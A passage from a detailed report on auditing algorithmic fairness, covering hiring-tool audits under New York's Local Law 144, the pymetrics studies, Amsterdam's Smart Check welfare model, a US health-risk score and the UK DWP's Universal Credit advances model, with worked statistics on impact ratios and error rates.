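A hospital that reported only the gap could claim the same success in all three cases, even though levelling down leaves ten more patients in group A undiagnosed and helps nobody in group B. An auditor should therefore ask for each group's rate before and after the change. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down results from mathematical convenience and has no overriding legal or ethical justification. Levelling up is harder because it may require new data, and it isn't always possible with a well-designed system.

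Earlier studies had found levelling down in image and language tasks. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks using tabular data and found a pattern closer to the third row. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose substantially in 38% to 84% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 31% to 63%.

Chen and colleagues then tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group benefited, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The overall selection rate was about one percentage point higher. But an employer with a fixed number of jobs can't select more people, and the method raises the same legal problem as group-specific thresholds.

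### The data behind the experiments

Much of this evidence comes from a few old datasets. Simson and colleagues describe Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as the usual choices and list problems including contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes. The German Credit records date from 1973 to 1975, and Cruz and Hardt note that coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. They left out German Credit, and also COMPAS because of measurement bias and because its inputs leak information about the outcome.

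The studies by Li, Chen, Hays and Laufer and their respective colleagues all used Adult, so their results are not fully independent. Even in the larger collection assembled by Simson and colleagues, nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. A lender in another country would need to run a test on its own applicants before relying on any of these figures.

Correcting the data can also make a model look fairer than it is. Narla cites a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study.

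A sound test result can become outdated when different people apply, as can a certificate for a fair representation. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in both groups, then expands into a region that soon supplies half of its group B applicants. If only 30% of those new applicants reach the threshold, group B's approval rate falls to 40%. If group A's rate stays at 50%, there is now a gap of 10 points, although nobody has changed the model.

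Narla proposes a monitor that adds up each month's excess over an allowed gap of 11 points and raises an alert when the total passes 10. If the gap is 15 points every month, the total grows by 4 a month and the alert comes in the third month. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated changes, so its rate of false alarms in real use is unknown. Commercial tools already recalculate fairness measures on live data, so a company that tested its model only at launch can't claim that there was no way to keep checking.

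## Audits of hiring tools

Researchers mostly test fairness methods on public datasets, because companies seldom show outsiders their products' decisions about real people. One exception is pymetrics, an American vendor that screened job applicants by how they played short online games. Three teams have tested its models: its own researchers, university auditors it paid, and a second academic group with records of more than 4 million applications. The company did well in the first two tests and badly in the third, mostly because the teams asked different questions.

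### Checking a model before anyone applies

To build a model for a client, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees play games it had designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. It trained the model to tell these employees apart from other people in its database, then recommended the applicants whose play resembled the employees'. If the client's workforce was mostly white men, such a model could easily favour white men. So pymetrics first tested each model on a reference group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. The company said it retrained the model if any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, and abandoned it if retraining failed.

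*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University checked in summer 2020 whether the code did this. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. As precautions, the auditors received the money before they delivered their findings, published the contract, kept the final say over what they wrote, and didn't tell the company in advance how they would test the code.

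The auditors read the code behind seven finished pymetrics models and a blank template, and found that it calculated the impact ratio correctly for both sexes and five racial groups. None of the models received race or sex as an input. The auditors then tried to get a biased model past the fairness check by manipulating the data about a client's employees. Each time, the code either flagged the resulting model or corrected it. However, they found that a data scientist could upload a model without running the check. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable.

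The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit had large exclusions. By agreement, they did not question the four-fifths rule or examine intersectional groups such as Black women. They also left out whether the games predict job performance, how the company customised models for particular clients, and its yearly checks on real applicants. A client could fairly conclude that the standard software would detect a model that failed on the reference group, but could infer little about its own applicants because the auditors could not confirm that the reference group resembled real job seekers.

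### Why pooled figures can hide a disparity

Researchers at pymetrics later compared selection rates among real applicants and found no impact ratio below 0.8 when they pooled all the applications. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues then obtained the company's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings.

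Their pooled figures agree with the company's. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, for a ratio of 0.90. But pooling can hide a disparity. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Second job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
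| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

The pooled ratio of 0.91 is well above four-fifths, but the ratio for the second job is far below it. The pooled ratio passes only because the first job favours group B, which doesn't help the people from group B whom the second employer turned away. Bommasani and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a vendor recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and the totals for men and women match. They point out that the US guidelines apply to each job separately, so they calculated a ratio for each position.

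### Testing hundreds of positions at once

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates r_A and r_B and n_A and n_B applicants, they calculated

z = (r_A − r_B) / √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) ),

where p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups really had the same chance of selection, z would be at least 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. For the second job, p is 0.5 and z is 0.20/0.071, or 2.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 times. With a tenth as many applicants, z would be only 0.9 and the gap would not count.

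At the 5% level, 772 fair positions would produce about 39 false alarms. The requirement of a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, but Bommasani and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when an analyst runs many tests. It works on p-values, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose an auditor tests five positions and gets these:

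| Rank | p-value | Limit: 0.05 × rank / 5 | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Four p-values are below 0.05, so the auditor would flag four positions without the correction. To apply the correction, the auditor finds the lowest row whose p-value meets its limit, then flags that position and all those above it, three in total. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions flagged this way are false alarms.

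These are the results for the pymetrics data:

| Applicants | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

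Whether the corrected or uncorrected results matter depends on who is using them. A regulator scanning every position for possible discrimination needs the correction for multiple tests. Someone who applied for one job and sues over that job has run only one test, so the uncorrected result is the natural one to cite. A lawyer who searches 772 positions for the worst one and then recruits a client needs the correction, as the regulator does. However, Bommasani and colleagues say the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since an agency can pick which employers to investigate.

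### What the 2026 study establishes

The two percentages have different denominators. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on race, not of all 1,746. The 25.87% is a share of applications from Black applicants, 39,986 in all. It is higher than 10.6% because the 82 positions attracted many applications, partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a large sample.

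In these positions, the models recommended Black applicants less often than the most selected racial group, by an average of 29 percentage points. At that group's rates, they would have recommended 11,513 more of those 39,986 applications. Black women, whom the 2020 audit could not consider separately, sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them.

The 2026 results do not show that the auditors made a mistake in 2020, because the auditors tested the software and not its outcomes. A model can pass a fairness test on a reference group and fail it on actual applicants. Some of the failing models may have been customised versions, which the auditors excluded. pymetrics told the auditors that it checked its models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed. The 2020 audit didn't cover that claim, and the 2026 results make it the obvious one to examine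 next.

The study also does not show that any employer broke the law, because its evidence bears on only the first step of a disparate impact case. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did the job, so they could not judge whether the models were job-related. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They did not see final hiring decisions, although they think an employer with about 2,400 applications per position is very likely to reject people the model does not recommend.

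Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. The company had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the problem because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants whose race was known. They are probably right about the number of affected positions, but the missing applicants could raise or lower the ratio for any single position.

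The study also found a harm that comparing groups within one position would not reveal. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, about 10% got no recommendation from any of them. The figure would have been about 3% if each model had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%. pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so someone whose results scored poorly on one model was likely to score poorly on the next. Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in an earlier experiment with fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections by different companies were roughly independent.

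### New York's Local Law 144

Vendors rarely hand over such records voluntarily, but a law New York City passed in 2021 requires some figures to be made public. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless they ensure that it has been audited for bias and give the required notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish such audits of commercial products.

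An independent auditor has to examine the tool within a year of its use, and the employer has to publish a summary on its website. The audit must report:

- for a tool that selects people, the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two;
- for a tool that scores people, the share of each of these groups that scores above the median;
- the impact ratio for each group;
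- the number of people it leaves out because their sex or race is unknown.

This law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies with it as fully as one that publishes 0.95, and can keep using the tool. The ratio could still help someone bring a case under ordinary discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces.

The measure for scoring tools can also miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, 15 from group A and 5 from group B, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33, but the audit does not have to include it.

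Auditors may also pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Bommasani and colleagues say the city's worked example appears to merge all the data into one calculation. An audit of the pymetrics records done this way would have given a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, and clients whose own positions had a much lower ratio could have posted that result on their websites.

### What employers published

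For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents, because the city keeps no central list. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

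At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. The law therefore exposed disparities, although it didn't require anyone to act on them. But Gerchick and colleagues found problems in how auditors produced the figures that could affect favorable results as easily as unfavorable ones.

One problem was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Under the law, an auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing by the highest rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because of this disagreement. Suppose a tool selects 80% of a small group, 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.63 when compared with the small group and 0.83 when compared with white applicants.

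Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data, and for another 9% Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the kind of data. In one audit, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit will show nearly equal results between groups for any tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores. In another audit, the test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

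The other 75% of audits used historical data, but a reader often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these likely contain results from the same analyses. They couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits. An applicant would learn very little from most of these documents about how a tool treated people applying for her job.

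### How missing data can reverse a pass

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the missing applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. Suppose a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

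s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the higher one that it selected them all.

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 people in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.90. Another 30 people did not state their group. If all 30 belonged to B and the tool rejected them, B's rate would be 45 of 130, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If the tool selected all 30, the ratio would be 1.15. If only 13 of the 30 belonged to B, the tool rejected all 13, and A's rate did not change, the ratio would still fall below the 0.8 needed to pass.

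When Gerchick and colleagues applied these bounds, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the people whose race is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share would fall to 28%, which is the fairer figure to quote against an employer. The employer could often narrow the range, because it knows whether the tool selected the people whose race it doesn't know. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report the selection rate for these people, which the law does not require.

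### Enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but only if the department notices a violation. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

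In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department found very little non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies. They also report that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

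The department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to list the employment decision tools they use. This could well produce more audits, but they would not be more informative, because an employer can fully comply using pooled data and a median score.

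### Audits as advertising

Vendors were already advertising their products as fair before the law took effect. In 2020 Raghavan and colleagues examined the public statements of 18 companies that sell pre-employment assessments, including claims of compliance with the four-fifths rule. Wilson and colleagues warn that a product built around the rule may put legal compliance ahead of other kinds of fairness, such as whether an assessment predicts performance equally well for every group.

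Vendors have used published audits to support claims that their tools are fair. Gerchick and colleagues describe one vendor's dashboard that marked every result for a tool in green, meaning "clear", although the audit used only test data. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had given a failing result.

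A company can make its audit result look better by choosing which data the auditor sees. An honest audit can also mislead if its result is repeated without its conditions. Wilson and colleagues list the conditions of their pymetrics audit at length, but the contract called for a report that pymetrics planned to give to its clients, and a busy recruiter may remember only that the company passed. A claim that a tool passed an audit is useful if it includes the position, the period, the cut-off score and the number of applicants whose race is unknown, all of which the phrase "independently audited" leaves out.

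Vendors have little reason to be more open. pymetrics let outsiders examine its code and later its records, and analysis of the records produced the most damaging published findings about its models. A competitor that posts one pooled ratio a year avoids this risk. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

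## Audits in welfare and health care

Auditors could compare selection rates in hiring, but nobody had records of which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Welfare offices and hospitals sometimes have more information about outcomes. Investigators note whether the benefit applications they check had anything wrong with them, and hospitals see how ill their patients are. An auditor can then measure a classifier's error rates as well as its selection rates for each group. The measured error rates depend on what the organisation recorded as the truth, and on whether it recorded anything about the people the classifier did not select.

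### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. That year it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to profile families who claimed childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and it opened its project to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which covers the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside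 Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon welfare applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (Trouw, 2025) reports that the city mainly hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

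The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

For its fairness test the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden, and that groups should bear it equally. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

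| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Every row except the last favours Dutch applicants, and the last favours non-Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of split. The city rejected the last measure because it thought the measure concerned the model's efficiency, not its effect on vulnerable people.

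The city's own measure can also hide a difference between the groups. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation, which on these figures was 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. If the city had cut the measure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, it would have reached its goal, but a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

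### The correction and the pilot

Before launch, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had staff recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

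The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose staff had labelled 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality "investigation-worthy", and 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality. If each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 people and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50. Swapping the two weights for the unlabelled cases makes those totals equal too, so the model no longer learns that one group needs investigating more often.

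Reweighting nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. However, the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before, and the false positive rate differed more between full-time parents and other people. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against people who belong to a combination of groups, such as women with a migration background.

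The city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed it.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were "investigation-worthy", whereas the caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may partly explain the change. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have had a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

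The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". So the city took on the burden of proving that the model was fair, and treated its failure to do so as a reason to stop. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte.

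Applicants went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's test had found biased. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

The city's official register entry for the project is also out of date. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* (the title in the machine-translated English version) lists the model as out of use, but still states that it treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was the finding before the pilot, and it didn't hold up in live use.

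### A fair score in an unfair process

Some people objected to Smart Check regardless of its error rates. The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was "disproportionate". Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input", which is accurate but incomplete, and a reader could easily take it for approval.

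No fairness test of the score could have resolved the council's objection, because wrongful investigations can be spread equally across groups and still be too many. The city's spokesperson partly conceded the point, saying that national welfare law "creates distrust" and obliges cities to punish people.

A fair score can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose a model wrongly flags 60 people in each of two equally large groups. If investigators then visit the homes of 45 of them in one group and 15 in the other, the model passes Amsterdam's test, but people in the first group are three times as likely to get an unwarranted home visit. To detect this, an auditor has to follow cases after they are scored. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does so for a public employment agency, using five years of real decisions from the whole recruitment process. It notes that few independent evaluations of deployed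 public systems exist.

### When the label decides the result

Every error rate for Smart Check compares the model's decision with a label that records whether a member of staff thought an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. If staff are quicker to suspect foreign applicants, some of the model's wrong flags against them will count as correct, and the audit will understate the harm to them.

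The best-known case of a misleading label comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as more nursing time. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such score at a large teaching hospital, using the records of about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that people who will cost more are in greater need. It did not use race.

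The score looked fair when judged on cost but was badly biased when judged on illness. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was roughly calibrated for cost within each group. But at the score that automatically qualified people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Both results are true because the hospital's Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients. One likely reason is that they have poorer access to care, and patients who get less treatment cost less. If two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one costs $8,000 a year and the other $6,200, a perfect prediction of cost ranks the first patient higher even though they are equally ill. Better data on past spending or a more accurate model would not help, because the model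 already predicts cost accurately.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally ill patients had had equal access to the programme, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. This assumes that the hospital could rank people by their actual illnesses, which it can't do in advance. They therefore also trained new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

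The algorithm's maker found the same problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined cost with health, which cut the measured bias by 84%. This was a test of a revised score and doesn't show what hospitals later used. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would have missed the cost-based score.

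Bad labels can also make a disparity appear where there is none. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) tested speech recognition on urban and rural speakers in India. The software seemed to perform differently for the two groups, but the difference disappeared once the researchers corrected the transcripts used as the right answers. Both an organisation accused of bias and a person told that its system is fair may therefore have good reason to question the labels.

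### The UK's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests for fraud risk. Staff review the high-risk requests and decide whether to pay.

Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* complained that DWP had reported a reassuring conclusion about fairness without the figures behind it. The charity then obtained an internal analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, yet the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection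 system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough" to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department had agreed to publish its analysis.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often staff then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. Each figure is a ratio to a comparison group, so 2 means twice as often. DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25, a version of the four-fifths rule.

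| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

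The figure of 49 rests on very few people, since those over 66 made up 0.1% of the data and mostly can't claim Universal Credit. The row for ages 55 to 65 is more important. The model referred these people nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and its referrals of them were correct much less often.

DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, since a group with more fraudulent requests should also have more referrals. This test is weak, because couples pass it with both ratios below 1 even though, if 40% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, fewer than 10% of the referrals of couples would be, which is a very large failure of predictive parity.

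The table can also be read by Amsterdam's measure. Let r be a group's referral ratio, c its ratio for correct referrals, and p the share of correct referrals in the comparison group. The ratio of wrong referrals is then

r × (1 − c × p) / (1 − p).

DWP doesn't give p, but the result is larger than r whenever c is below 1. People aged 55 to 65 were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have the model refer a request that staff later approved. For non-UK nationals the ratio was about 2.3. Amsterdam abandoned its model over much smaller differences, such as the 22% difference between women and men.

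An unnecessary referral delayed payment by a median of one day in Britain, while in Amsterdam it could lead to a home visit. Even a one-day delay can matter to the British applicants, who asked for money because they couldn't wait for their first payment.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measured only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age. It analyses a characteristic only when at least 70% of people have provided answers, and too few of those referred had answered its optional equality questions. The assessment therefore does not cover race, sex or disability. DWP warns that reporting an illness is not the same as being legally disabled.

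### The people nobody checks

Amsterdam's false positive share and both of DWP's ratios are practical to calculate because an auditor needs to know the truth only about the people the model flagged. False negative and false positive rates also depend on the people it didn't flag. If staff check only the cases the model selects, the agency lacks this information about everyone else, just as a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

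Checking a random sample of the cases a model did not flag helps to estimate how much fraud it missed. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 requests, and its model flags 500, of which 150 are fraudulent. Staff also check a random 475 of the other 9,500 and find 5 frauds. That suggests the model missed about 100 frauds in total, so it caught 150 of 250, or 60%. Because this estimate rests on only 5 cases, the 95% interval for the missed frauds runs from about 30 to 230, which means the model could have caught between 39% and 82% of all frauds. The range would be wider for a single age group or nationality.

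DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests and uses it to show that the model is effective. High-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a mixed control sample. The published assessment doesn't give missed-fraud rates by group, which could show whether the model overlooks fraud among younger people while it sends staff to check older ones. DWP writes that the control sample mixed high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio couldn't exceed 2, so DWP presumably took the same fraction of each kind or reweighted them.

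Every random check takes staff time from riskier cases and burdens someone the agency has no reason to suspect. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) examines the same conflict in US tax audits, where the tax authority wants to find unpaid tax but also needs a sound estimate for the whole population. According to the study, the authority may not know taxpayers' race.

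An agency that retrains its model only on cases it chose to check may also carry its old suspicions into the new version. This can raise or lower measured fairness. In the experiments in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), false labels did harm when they exaggerated fraud in the disadvantaged group, but improved the fairness measures when they lowered that group's recorded fraud rate. A good fairness score from such records is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has checked the labels.

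### How DWP used its results, and the replies

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It based this on the model's effectiveness, the short delay and the fact that a person makes every decision. Staff don't see the risk score or know that the case came from the model, which sensibly protects against their simply agreeing with it. But a human decision after the referral can't undo an unequal number of referrals. DWP also accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

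The government has since used the assessment to answer other questions. A minister cited it in Parliament to defend the model (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*). In December 2025, DWP published a transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that quotes the assessment's conclusion under both "impact assessments" and "risks and mitigations". DWP withheld the model's design and most details of its data from the record because it said they could help fraudsters.

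Auditors and campaigners have also questioned what the model achieves. It had saved an estimated £4.4 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that staff rejected about 7,000 of the requests the model flagged over three years, while DWP paid 1.4 million advances in a single year. Caroline Selman of Public Law Project told a sister publication of Trendall's outlet that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. This is a strong reply because DWP's case for keeping the model depends on its benefits outweighing the disparities. Amnesty International argued that the department may have built systems "untestable for discrimination" and then used that as an excuse.

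The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry in August 2026, concluding that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown the authority, partly through classified information, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". But other inputs can still be proxies for nationality, which would fit the high referral ratio for non-UK nationals in DWP's table. The authority may have seen separate figures for EU citizens, but nobody outside it can check whether it did.

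DWP is extending its use of such models. It had four more in development and testing in 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making the decisions. The findings of the 2025 assessment can't be applied to that model, which is used on different people for a different purpose.

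## Fairness tests in lawsuits, investigations and regulation

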